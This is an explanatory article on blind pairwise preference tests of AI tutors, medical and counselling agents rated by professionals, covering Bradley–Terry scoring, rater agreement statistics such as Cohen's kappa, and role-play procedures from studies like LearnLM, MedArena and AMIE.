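# Blind preference tests of AI conversational agents with domain professionals as raters

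## What a blind preference test measures

In a blind preference test, raters judge which of two AI conversational agents did better without knowing which system is which. They can usually also declare a tie. Most of these votes come from the general public or paid crowd workers. In a smaller group of tests, the raters are working professionals: teachers for AI tutors, physicians for medical assistants, and therapists for agents that offer emotional support. Often these professionals also talk to the agents themselves, playing the role of a pupil, patient or customer.

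Suppose a school wants to choose between two AI tutors, A and B. A mathematics teacher receives a card describing a thirteen-year-old who believes that a quarter is more than a third because four is more than three. The child has homework due in twenty minutes and doesn't want to think about it. The teacher plays this child in a conversation with tutor A, which explains common denominators in one clear paragraph and gives the answer. The teacher then starts a new conversation with tutor B, using the same card. Tutor B asks the child to picture one pizza cut into three slices and another cut into four, and to say which slice is bigger. The child grumbles, understands, and gets the next question wrong, and the conversation continues for another ten minutes. Afterwards, the teacher answers one question, which tutor helped more, and picks B.

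That is one match-up. The card is the scenario. It fixes the situation, the persona and the goal, so that both tutors face the same misconception and another teacher can repeat the match-up later. The teacher at the keyboard is the role-player, who plays a child and misunderstands or resists in response to what the tutor has just written, which a stored list of prompts cannot do. Many tests add reviewers, who read the two finished conversations without having taken part in either. Reviewers can read slowly and go back, which is hard to do while playing a thirteen-year-old, and several of them can judge the same pair. The vote is the measurement. It records which tutor was preferred but not by how much, so a vote for B looks the same whether B was slightly better or A was useless.

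### Comparing and scoring

The school could instead have asked each teacher to talk to one tutor and rate it from one to five, then chosen the tutor with the higher average. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, when planning tests of a Google tutor. They judged that rating systems one at a time is faster and cheaper, but that the ratings are harder to calibrate and carry each rater's biases. They considered side-by-side comparison more expensive and subject to bias from the order in which people see the two systems.

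Calibration is the serious problem. One teacher gives a four where another gives a three, and the same teacher's standards may change between January and June. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), Smith, Hsu and colleagues had crowd workers rate chatbots one at a time and found that the scores depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because the pool of workers changed from day to day. To get comparable scores, they ended up running all four chatbots at the same time.

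Much larger evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous language models and vote on the answers. Visitors can choose a winner, call a tie, or say that both answers are bad. A "both are bad" vote is an absolute judgment, because it depends on what the visitor considers acceptable. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. Changes in who was voting cannot fully explain the rise in "both are bad" votes, because individual voters also became harsher.

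The voters were members of the public, and "both are bad" is a cruder measure than a five-point scale, but the mechanism proposed by Chen and colleagues would also apply to a panel of teachers. They suggest that an absolute rating depends on the rater's standard, which shifts as people get used to better AI, while choosing between two answers side by side doesn't require one. A school that scored tutor A last year and tutor B this year would be comparing the two panels' expectations as much as the two tutors.

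A blind preference test doesn't measure whether either agent is adequate. Two AI tutors may both be bad even if raters prefer one of them in 80% of comparisons.

Comparison is also not always more sensitive than scoring. Smith and colleagues tested five methods on three pairs of chatbots, and in each pair they expected a particular chatbot to win. Where the two chatbots differed mainly in the length of their replies, workers who compared whole conversations preferred the expected winner 77% of the time, while scores given at the end of single conversations translated into a win rate of only 58%. Where the chatbots differed in size, the figures were 56% and 60%, so scoring did slightly better. This evidence is limited because it covers only three pairs of older chatbots. The result on length also deserves some suspicion, because placing two texts side by side makes visible differences easier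 to notice, and length is among the most obvious.

### One reply or a whole conversation

In the simplest comparison, a rater sees one prompt and two replies. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) point out in *ACUTE-EVAL* that a rater who sees only one reply from a chatbot cannot notice that it repeats itself. *TurnWise* (2026), a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge, found that skill in extended conversation is a separate dimension from skill at single replies. In tutoring, for example, Tutor A's opening paragraph on common denominators may well be the better first reply, but Tutor B's advantage appears only once the child has answered.

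Judging a whole conversation also has drawbacks. It takes more attention than judging single turns, and Jurenka and colleagues thought it required raters with expertise in teaching, whereas less expert people could judge single turns. In the experiments of Smith and colleagues, ratings of later replies tended to predict the final score better than ratings of earlier ones, which suggests that people partly judge a conversation by how well they remember it ending. Readers of a finished transcript can also miss what a participant would notice at once. One of the three pairs of chatbots in those experiments matched a chatbot trained in dialogue against one without that training, whose replies often made little sense in context. Workers who chose between the two at every turn of a live conversation favoured the trained chatbot in 93% of conversations, while workers who compared whole transcripts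 favoured it 70% of the time.

Public arenas allow conversations of several turns, but most send each user message to both models at once. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, Google's LearnLM Team (2025) objected that this design cannot show how each model would guide a student through a full interaction, and ran an arena in which teachers talked to one model and then the other. In the example, Tutor A has given the answer and Tutor B has asked which slice is bigger, but the child can send only one reply to both. "The one from the pizza with three" answers Tutor B but makes no sense as a reply to Tutor A, while "Thanks, next question" suits Tutor A but leaves Tutor B's question unanswered. Whatever the child types, at least one of the two conversations becomes unrealistic.

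There is also a reasonable case for sending both models identical messages. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a large survey of public preferences that did this on purpose, with a median conversation of six turns. It argues that separate conversations diverge because a brief answer and a long tutorial invite different follow-up questions, so the rater compares two conversations instead of two models.

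When a role-player talks to two agents in turn, the conversations drift apart for two reasons. The role-player may be more patient the second time or happen to type a better question. This is noise, and it averages out over enough match-ups in random order. The agents also cause drift, because a tutor that asks questions gets different replies from a tutor that gives answers. Anyone choosing a tutor needs the test to capture that difference. Sending both agents identical messages removes both kinds of drift, and collecting more votes can't recover the second. The shared-message design is therefore well suited to comparing how models respond to a given context, but poorly suited to comparing how they lead a conversation.

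Conversations in the public arenas are rarely long enough for this to matter. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported an average of 1.3 turns per vote. According to *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the site, now called Arena, keeps the same two models for follow-up messages only until the visitor votes, then draws new ones.

### From paired comparisons to professional raters

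The method is much older than chatbots. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone put paired comparison on a mathematical footing in 1927, as a way to measure things, such as attitudes, for which no ruler exists. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that most arenas use today. It gives each competitor a strength, a single number, and derives the chance of winning from the difference. If tutor A has strength a and tutor B has strength b, then

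P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(b − a))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal strengths give one half. If a exceeds b by 1.1, then exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and A wins 1/1.33 of the votes, or 75%.

Analysts apply the formula in reverse, starting from the votes and finding the strengths that make those votes most probable. With only two agents, the strengths just restate the win rate, so the model becomes useful when there is a third. Suppose B beats a third tutor, C, in 60% of their match-ups, which puts b about 0.4 above c. Then a is 1.5 above c, and the formula predicts that A will beat C about 82% of the time, even if no teacher has compared the two. This prediction assumes that one number is enough to describe each agent. If C did well with the reluctant pupils A handles badly, C might beat A while losing to B, even though A beats B, and no set of strengths could represent all three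 results. The basic formula also doesn't cover ties, so analysts must handle them separately.

Chatbot researchers first used paired comparison mostly on single replies. ACUTE-EVAL extended it to whole conversations. Li and colleagues showed crowd workers two complete dialogues side by side, each between a chatbot and a person, and asked a question with two possible answers, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The workers were reviewers in the sense used above, since they had not held the conversations. On one task that already had scores on a numbered scale, paired comparison found statistically significant differences in eight of ten pairs, while the scores found them in six. On another task, the pairwise results also ranked seven chatbots and the humans without cycles. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) soon adopted ACUTE-EVAL as its main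 human evaluation.

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, replaced the fixed tasks given to crowd workers with visitors' own questions to gain scale and variety. Visitors voted without pay. Chiang and colleagues chose comparison because they saw no way to hold so many different people to a common grading standard. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million a year later. Arena's *FAQ* invites everyone to take part, on the principle that good evaluation should reflect "lived experience, not just expert opinion."

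Judging answers by user preference is reasonable for many purposes, but it works less well when users are poorly placed to judge. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students recheck 160 Arena votes, with access to a search engine and three to five minutes for each. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters who had made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They also expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, whose questions might not resemble those asked in specialised fields.

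Jurenka and colleagues noted that learners cannot always judge teaching or accuracy, and a child who thinks a quarter is more than a third is especially poorly placed to do so. They also noted that teachers, though harder to recruit, give the most valid judgements of teaching. Teachers also decide whether a tutor is used in the classroom. It is ethically hard to justify trying out a possibly inferior tutor on real pupils, whereas a paid adult can consent to play a pupil. In medicine, a site called MedArena similarly relies on professionals, with clinicians comparing models on their own questions. It checks American users against a professional network or the national register of providers (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *MedArena*). The site gathered 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians in about eight months. Chatbot Arena was already collecting that many votes in a day or so in early 2024.

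### What the vote expresses

The teacher who picked B might have been reporting an experience, having felt less lost with B while playing the child. The teacher might instead have been making a professional judgment that B taught well, regardless of how the child felt, or predicting that real thirteen-year-olds who used B would do better on Friday's test. These can conflict. For example, a teacher could think that A was more pleasant for the child but B was the better tutor. In the LearnLM Team's arena, role-playing teachers rated two models equally on how well they had served the learning goal, while experts who read the same conversations preferred one of them.

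Professionals cannot speak equally well for all three. They can report the user's experience only second-hand, because a teacher who understands fractions cannot be confused by a bad explanation of them. Smith and colleagues point out that both experts and crowd workers may be the wrong audience for a given system. MedArena largely avoids this problem because its clinicians ask their own questions, which makes them users as well as professionals. Professionals do have authority on the quality of the work. An experienced teacher knows that giving the answer to a child in a hurry is a common failing, and can recognise it in a tutor that the child would recommend.

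The vote gives the least support to a forecast of outcomes, which is the reading a school, a hospital or a developer would most like to have. Nobody in the match-up learned anything about fractions, so the vote does not measure learning. The LearnLM Team acknowledge this limit in their own results and call for randomised trials with students to find out whether good teaching behaviour produces learning.

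The wording of the question partly determines whether the role-player reports an experience ("Which tutor helped you more?") or gives a professional opinion ("Which tutor taught better?"). "Which would you give to your own class?" comes closest to asking for a forecast, though a teacher might also consider parents or the amount of marking when answering.

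## Choosing professional raters and measuring how far they agree

A professional's vote is more informative than a layperson's only if the professional knows the specific work being tested. A licence shows that someone may practise, and years in the job make it likely that they have seen the common failures, but neither guarantees that knowledge. For example, a head of physics with thirty years' experience may never have had to explain to a thirteen-year-old why a quarter is less than a third.

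### Who counts as a professional

Studies differ widely in the qualifications they require of raters. Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Roleplaying with Structure*, recruited therapists with graduate degrees in psychology to compare counselling models. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, had sixteen mid-level or senior managers rate AI-written business advice. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TheraMind*, say only that their raters were trained annotators with expertise in psychology, which could describe a practising clinician or a student. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two people who verified chatbot responses but had no clinical training chose between health answers in a blinded test. Readers can learn from their choices what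 careful lay people prefer in a health answer, but little about whether a doctor would approve.

Licences are the easiest credential to check because public registers often list them, and MedArena uses one for its American clinicians. Management and creative writing have no register, so researchers rely on job titles and degrees. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used 28 writers from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes that had also required them to teach, and no writer judged their own work. Researchers can also test raters' skill directly. Before their main experiment, Ozturk Birim and colleagues asked three management academics to find ambiguities that the researchers had planted in business scenarios, and the academics classified 80% to 93% of them correctly. A school could do the same by including a few conversations with a known teaching error in a trial round.

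The match between specialty and question matters too. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five experts, mostly in computer science, to judge long AI-written answers to research questions. In one condition the experts chose questions in or near their own field, and in the other they wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, such as their own research. They then reviewed cases where their judgement of whether a passage was relevant differed from a language model's. In both conditions they insisted on their own answer only about one time in six. Experts working near their field accepted the model's answer more often, whereas experts on their own topics tended to call the difference subjective. General knowledge of a field may therefore do little to stop a rater from being swayed by a confident, plausible answer. The evidence is thin, since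 there were only five experts and the two conditions used different questions. Hwang and colleagues also think that someone near the field may be a better judge than a deep specialist if a test is meant to show what an ordinary researcher would want.

Even a pool of well-qualified raters can be biased by who chooses to join. Clinicians who volunteer for a website that compares language models are probably keener on them than clinicians who stay away. Pay also affects who takes part. Hwang and colleagues recruited through the freelance site Upwork at an average of $31 an hour. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, so each rater's ranking, which covers three pairwise comparisons, cost about $25. Senior hospital doctors would be unlikely to work at that rate, so such a pool tilts towards people early in their careers or between jobs. Hwang and colleagues did not test whether a different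 rate would have changed the verdicts.

Familiarity with a product could bias votes for or against it. A teacher who has used tutor A every day for a year may have grown used to its manner or tired of its faults. A single question about which systems raters use lets analysts compare regular users of A with everyone else. People who helped to build one of the agents shouldn't rate it.

Screening raters to protect their well-being also changes who votes. Before showing raters messages from people in distress, Vu and colleagues gave them the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on symptoms of depression, and turned away anyone who scored five or more until their well-being improved. This rule excludes therapists who are feeling low and might read a reply differently.

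### Where professionals and lay raters diverge

The most direct evidence on conversational support comes from *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply three times to each of about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no instructions about its role, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. They noted that a reply can soothe the writer, reframe the situation or endorse the writer's account. If someone writes that their sister ruined their wedding on purpose, "That sounds so painful" soothes, "could she have been overwhelmed that day?" reframes, and "she clearly wanted to hurt you" endorses. Replies as a friend endorsed more and reframed less than the default replies, while replies as a therapist did the opposite.

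Two clinically trained raters coded 60 of the replies for these behaviours, and 94 American adults rated replies from the same pool, about three adults to a reply. The majority of lay raters on each reply caught only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked, but seldom saw endorsement where the experts agreed there was none. They caught 86% of the instances of soothing but also reported it in 41% of the cases where both experts said it was absent. Lay raters seem to notice warmth easily, sometimes too easily, and to miss when a warm reply takes sides. They also found the three versions about equally helpful, with averages between 2.73 and 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4.

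The sample is small, at thirty instances, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 42% to 75%. Endorsement can also be the right response when someone really has been treated badly. A more important limitation for preference tests is that the experts coded what the replies did and never said which reply they preferred. The result shows something lay voters overlook, but we can only guess that therapists would have voted differently.

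In a study of creative writing, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed the same blind pairs of short excerpts to 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers. In each pair, a trained writer had written one excerpt and an AI model the other, both imitating the same well-known author. When the models worked from ordinary prompts, the MFA-trained readers preferred the AI excerpt for writing quality about 27% of the time, going by the reported odds ratios, compared with about 57% for the general readers.

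The gap narrowed when the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works. The MFA-trained readers then preferred the AI excerpt in 58% of pairs, and the general readers in 70%. This seems to be partly because the trained readers had been penalising recognisable AI habits, including clichés, which the general readers didn't mind. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) similarly identifies a group of mostly lay readers who reward readability and a rich vocabulary.

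The professional verdict is not the right one for every purpose. For example, a publisher selling to the general public has good reason to care about the 57%.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

If professionals are to supply the verdict, it matters whether a different professional would have supplied the same one. Raw agreement is the share of match-ups on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two teachers each read the same 100 pairs of conversations with tutors A and B, and vote as follows:

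| | Teacher 2: B wins | Teacher 2: tie | Teacher 2: A wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1: B wins | 82 | 4 | 4 | 90 |
| Teacher 1: tie | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Teacher 1: A wins | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

The teachers agree on 82 + 1 + 1 = 84 match-ups, so raw agreement is 84%. But two people who both vote for B nine times in ten will agree often without reading anything. If each teacher had dealt out the same totals at random, both would have chosen B in 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of match-ups, both would have called a tie in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, and both would have chosen A in another 0.25%. That makes 81.5% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters actually fill:

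kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) ≈ 0.14

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. If the teachers had split their votes evenly among the three verdicts, chance agreement would have been 33%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

Each of the two teachers preferred B in 90 of 100 match-ups, which gives the school a clear answer about which tutor is better overall, even though their kappa is only 0.14. Kappa is low because the teachers rarely agreed on the exceptions. Each did not pick B in ten match-ups, and they gave the same verdict on only two of those. The school therefore shouldn't rely on either teacher to find the conversations that B handled badly.

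The gap between raw agreement and kappa also appears in real data. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports 78% raw agreement on pairwise preferences but a Fleiss's kappa, which allows more than two raters, of 0.39. The raters were language models, but both figures are calculated the same way for people.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements equally, so on an ordered scale it penalizes small ones too heavily. A four against a five counts as much as a one against a five. Quadratic weighting gives each disagreement a weight equal to the square of its distance divided by the square of the largest possible distance. On a five-point scale, a gap of one point has a weight of 1/16, a gap of two has a weight of 1/4, and a gap of four has a weight of 1. Weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance.

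Win, tie and loss are also ordered, so weighted kappa can be calculated from the teachers' table. A win against a tie has a weight of 1/4 and a win against a loss has a weight of 1. The observed weighted disagreement is 8 × 1/4 + 8 × 1 = 10, the amount expected by chance is 11.375, and weighted kappa is 1 − 10/11.375, or 0.12. Weighting doesn't raise these two teachers' kappa, because half of their disagreements are reversals. On rating scales, where most disagreements are over a single point, weighted kappa is usually higher than plain kappa, so a weighted 0.6 and an unweighted 0.6 don't mean the same level of agreement.

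### How far experts agree

In the emotional-support study, the quadratic-weighted kappa between the two trained raters was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement, the behaviour that lay raters missed most often. The endorsement figure is very uncertain because there were only 60 replies, and its 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64. Lay raters agreed far less. Chi and colleagues measured their agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies and not from the raters. It was 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsement.

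Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found a similar spread among three experts who rated 200 supportive conversations on 21 qualities. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The experts agreed well on behaviour they could point to in the text, such as giving practical advice (0.77) or asking about the other person's experiences (0.76). They agreed much less on whether a reply conveyed understanding of those experiences (0.29). A single question such as "which therapist was better?" combines both kinds of quality, and each rater decides how to weigh them.

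The lowest agreement figure comes from the sixteen managers. Each rated ten AI-written decisions on four criteria, and Ozturk Birim and colleagues calculated how similarly each pair of managers had ordered the resulting 40 scores. The average rank correlation was 0.158, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and individual pairs ranged from −0.24 to 0.88. Some of the low agreement is an artefact of high scores. The managers gave an average of 4.58 out of 5, and when nearly every score is a four or a five, small differences in mood decide the order. Choosing between two pieces of advice would have forced them to discriminate. The three academics in the same project had reached a kappa of 0.73 when classifying the planted ambiguities, a task with right answers.

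Experts can also agree well on preferences. The raters recruited by Hu and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.697 when comparing counselling agents, though they judged only 20 cases and used a shared evaluation standard. Chakrabarty and colleagues report 0.41 among MFA-trained readers judging the quality of excerpts in the ordinary-prompt condition, compared with 0.08 among general readers.

These figures depend heavily on which systems are being compared and how ties are counted. Hwang and colleagues found that experts agreed more when the systems differed widely in quality. Their experts agreed on 55% of pairs when it counted as a disagreement for one expert to declare a tie and another to pick a winner, and on 82.9% under a more lenient rule. They describe that rule as giving half credit for such cases, but half credit could raise 55% to 77.5% at most, so the actual calculation must have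 given more credit than that.

### Error or difference of opinion

Low agreement has two common explanations. Raters may misjudge which agent is better because they are rushed, tired or unskilled, or they may hold different but defensible views of what good work is.

A case from Vu and colleagues seems to show two therapists disagreeing on professional grounds. A parent writes that their adult daughter has asked for space because she finds them too involved in her life, and asks whether that is fair. One model replies with a question about what being "involved" means to the parent. The other replies that an adult has the right to make her own choices, and suggests looking for a balance. One therapist chose the first reply because it was like a therapist's, and found the second closer to psychological education and too early in giving an answer. Another therapist chose the second reply, arguing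 that if this parent has trouble respecting other people's boundaries, being clear about boundaries matters more than being gentle.

Neither therapist has obviously made a mistake. The second added that they would probably have chosen the gentler reply if they had known more about the parent's beliefs. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the scenario, which left out information a therapist would need, and a fuller brief might have removed that part.

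The reasons experts give for their scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts scored business proposals and later wrote down their criteria. The researchers adjusted a language model to imitate each expert's scores. Adding the expert's criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, or rationalise their scores afterwards, but the model may instead have used the criteria badly.

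A better test is whether raters agree with themselves. A rater with a settled professional view should vote the same way next month, unlike one who is guessing. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to score some proposals again after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged. The rest had moved by one point, more often up than down. The percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight scores. Even so, the result does not fit easily with the researchers' conclusion that disagreement often reflects legitimate diversity, because differences between schools of thought can't explain why an expert's own scores changed. The experts may have had good reasons for changing their minds, but a one-point shift would still be enough to reverse a vote between two closely matched agents.

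There is also some evidence of stable differences between experts. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's overall rankings with that expert's ratings of separate qualities. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Random error would not produce such a personal pattern, although with at most thirty pairs per expert, some of it could be luck. Random error and stable differences probably both contribute to disagreement, but nobody has measured well how much each contributes.

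The proportions matter because the remedies differ. If disagreement is error, it helps to add raters to each match-up and take the majority vote. If one tutor is better and each teacher independently recognises it 70% of the time, the majority of three teachers is right 78% of the time, and the majority of five 84%. Averaging scores helps in the same way. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if single managers' scores correlate at 0.158, the average of three managers has a reliability of about 0.36, and the average of all sixteen about 0.75. But pooling only removes errors that differ from rater to rater. In the emotional-support study, the lay majority still missed 12 of 30 endorsements because so many lay raters had overlooked the same thing.

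If raters disagree because their preferences legitimately differ, adding raters only measures the split more precisely, and majority voting distorts it. Suppose 60% of therapists favour an agent that asks questions and 40% favour one that gives guidance, and each would always vote the same way. Counting individual votes gives the questioning agent a win rate of 60%. Letting a random panel of five decide each match-up by majority raises this to 68%, and panels of 25 raise it to 85%, although no therapist has changed their mind. Vu and colleagues adopted majority voting because their experts came from different therapeutic schools, but majority voting hides the most disagreement in that situation.

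Researchers can estimate how much of the disagreement between raters is error and how much is difference of opinion by giving some raters the same match-ups again after a few weeks, with the order of the agents reversed. If teachers contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is mostly error, and three or five votes per match-up will help settle close calls. If they repeat their own votes but differ from their colleagues, the panel needs members from each school of thought, and the results should report a three-to-two split in full, not just the majority's choice.

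## Role-playing the user

If a role-player behaves in ways a real pupil or patient never would, every reviewer who later reads the conversation is judging how the agent handles an unrealistic person, whereas a reviewer who misreads a conversation affects only one vote. Google's education researchers have published a detailed procedure for controlling role-play. Their results also show that people can judge a tutor very differently after talking to it than after reading a transcript.

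### The LearnLM procedure

*LearnLM* (2024), by Google's LearnLM Team, describes tests of LearnLM, a tutoring model the team had trained to follow a teacher's instructions about how to teach. The role-players held advanced degrees and had tutored for at least two years. Each session began with short role-play training and a quiz, and those who passed chose a scenario from a bank of 49.

In one scenario, the role-player plays a high-school student who must discuss Yorick's skull, from *Hamlet*, in class the next day and who found the play dry and hard to understand. The persona lists habits to act out, such as asking unrelated questions, steering the conversation away from schoolwork and arguing with the tutor. A conversation plan gives the student's background and, in many scenarios, particular things to say or do. The scenario also sets the tutor's instructions and the opening message, which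 asks the tutor to explain the skull's significance and to be quick. The software sends the opening message automatically and gives both tutors the same instructions, so the two conversations are identical until the tutor's first reply.

After that, the role-player improvises. The conversation must last at least ten messages, five from each side. The role-player then fills in a questionnaire about whether they achieved the learning goal, how warm and competent the tutor seemed, and whether they would use it again. They repeat the scenario with the other tutor, fill in the same questionnaire, and compare the two, mostly on seven-point scales. The team randomised the order of the tutors and did not label them.

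A separate pool of experts then read the transcripts. They rated the tutor in each conversation separately on 29 points of teaching before comparing the two tutors. The team collected 2,360 conversations and aimed for three reviewers per pair. Its report gives inconsistent participant counts, with both 186 and 168 role-players and both 248 and 228 reviewers.

The procedure grew out of simpler tests that Google reported in May 2024. In those, people with graduate-level knowledge played learners in their own subject, always discussing an educational video, and the only comparison was between an early LearnLM and the Gemini model behind it. By December, the scenarios also covered homework, essays and topics with no material, and LearnLM's competitors included models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tutor's instructions were also new. Educators had told Google that good tutoring varies too much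 between classrooms for one definition, and that they wanted tutors to obey a teacher's rules even when pupils try to get round them. Role-players were therefore regularly asked to play a pupil who does this.

### The arena of May 2025

The team ran a larger version in May 2025 and described it in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*. They kept the 49 scenarios and the two stages but cut the teaching rubric to 25 points. In the first stage, 189 educators role-played 1,333 match-ups. In the second, 206 reviewers made 4,306 assessments, or about 3.2 per match-up. The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI o3, a fixed version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and "ChatGPT-4o", the version then used in the ChatGPT app.

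Reviewers answered the question "Which tutor demonstrated better tutoring?" With ties excluded, they chose Gemini in 61.0% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o, 71.3% with Claude, 74.2% with o3 and 81.8% with GPT-4o. The team reports an overall figure of 73.2% for Gemini.

Google was testing its own model. Blinding stopped raters from favouring Gemini because of its maker, but Google also wrote the scenarios, the tutors' instructions and the rubric. It had trained LearnLM to follow this kind of teaching instruction and had recently built those abilities into Gemini. A rival that gave answers quickly therefore lost on a quality Google had chosen to emphasise. The comments suggest that most of the outside educators valued that quality too, so the result probably isn't just a product of Google's choices. Scenarios written by another organisation would be a better check.

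The match-ups also seem to have covered only four of the ten possible pairings of the five models, with Gemini in every one. According to the team, an average of 6.8 educators role-played each pairing in each scenario. Four pairings across 49 scenarios would give about 1,333 match-ups, the total reported. If only those pairings were used, the ranking of the other four models depends entirely on their results against Gemini. Claude and o3 tied for third place. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, their results against Gemini imply that Claude would beat o3 about 54% of the time, but no educator would have compared the two directly.

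### Why role-players and reviewers disagreed

The team asked the role-players in which conversation they had been better able to achieve their learning goal, and they ranked Gemini and ChatGPT-4o equally. When the team asked reviewers of the same conversations which tutor had better helped the student achieve that goal, the reviewers ranked Gemini clearly first.

Role-players cast fewer votes than reviewers, but if they had shared the reviewers' preference of around 61% for Gemini, it would probably still have been visible. Each pairing had about 333 match-ups, so the margin of error is roughly five percentage points, or a little more after removing ties and accounting for repeated votes by the same person.

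The team's explanation is that what a student finds helpful at the time often differs from good teaching. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but added that it was no good at all as a tutor. A teacher who plays a lazy pupil faithfully should welcome a tutor that writes the essay, so the better the teacher plays the part, the less the vote will reflect what they know about teaching. A role-player who is busy thinking up the next excuse also has less time to notice whether the tutor checked the pupil's understanding.

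Not all role-players voted in character. One who had played an overwhelmed student preferred another model over Gemini because it "respected my time and situation". Another chose Gemini because "in reality" it had forced them to think for themselves. The tie between Gemini and ChatGPT-4o may therefore combine votes cast as students with votes cast as teachers. Separating role-play from rating helps because reviewers then only have to rate.

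Slow replies could also explain some of the gap between the two groups. Several role-players complained that Gemini took minutes to respond, and one reported waiting ten minutes. At least one preferred ChatGPT-4o for this reason. Google had run Gemini on experimental servers and saw no such trouble with the other companies' models. A pupil would be right to dislike a ten-minute wait, but the delay came from the servers used for the test, and only the role-players experienced it because the transcripts didn't show it.

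Delays probably don't fully explain the gap, because a similar one had appeared in December 2024 with different models. In *LearnLM*, reviewers preferred LearnLM to both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while role-players had no substantial preference in either comparison. Both groups preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o. The role-players' comments fit the team's explanation. Those who preferred LearnLM were more likely to mention that it challenged them, kept them on topic or declined to give answers away. Those who preferred another tutor were somewhat more likely to mention clarity, the amount of information or the style of conversation, and one found LearnLM "a bit patronizing".

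Reviewers provide better evidence about whether a tutor teaches in a way that professionals approve of, and role-players about friction, such as waiting, condescension or too many questions. If pupils must use the tutor in class, supervised by a teacher, the school has good reason to follow the reviewers. If they will use it alone at home, a tie among role-players is a warning, since a child who is annoyed by Tutor B's questions can switch to Tutor A.

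### Actors as patients

Medicine already had a suitable form of role-play in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), where candidates move between timed stations and at each one meet a trained actor who portrays a clinical case. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, adapted this exam to compare 20 primary care physicians with AMIE, a Google system that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests diagnoses.

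Twenty people with OSCE experience acted out 159 cases. For each case, an actor had two text consultations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order. The actor rated both consultations, and then three specialists in the relevant field did too. The specialists had the correct diagnosis to refer to. Reviewers of tutoring don't have this advantage, because there is no single correct way to teach a lesson on Hamlet, for example. The study used ratings instead of a direct vote and compared an AI system with people, so it is related to the blind preference test described here but is not an example of one.

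Actors and specialists largely agreed. The actors rated AMIE significantly higher on 25 of 26 criteria, and the specialists did so on 30 of 32. Patients and doctors both want a clear explanation and a correct diagnosis, so they may have had less to disagree about than in tutoring. The format may also have led both groups to favor AMIE, because the physicians weren't used to consulting by live text chat and AMIE wrote longer, more structured replies.

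Later AMIE studies kept actors as patients but gave them harder roles. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), the actors uploaded skin photographs, laboratory results and electrocardiograms during the chat. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), they consulted the AI, a less experienced physician, or a clinician from a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, each case ran over several visits, so actors had to keep the patient's story consistent across them.

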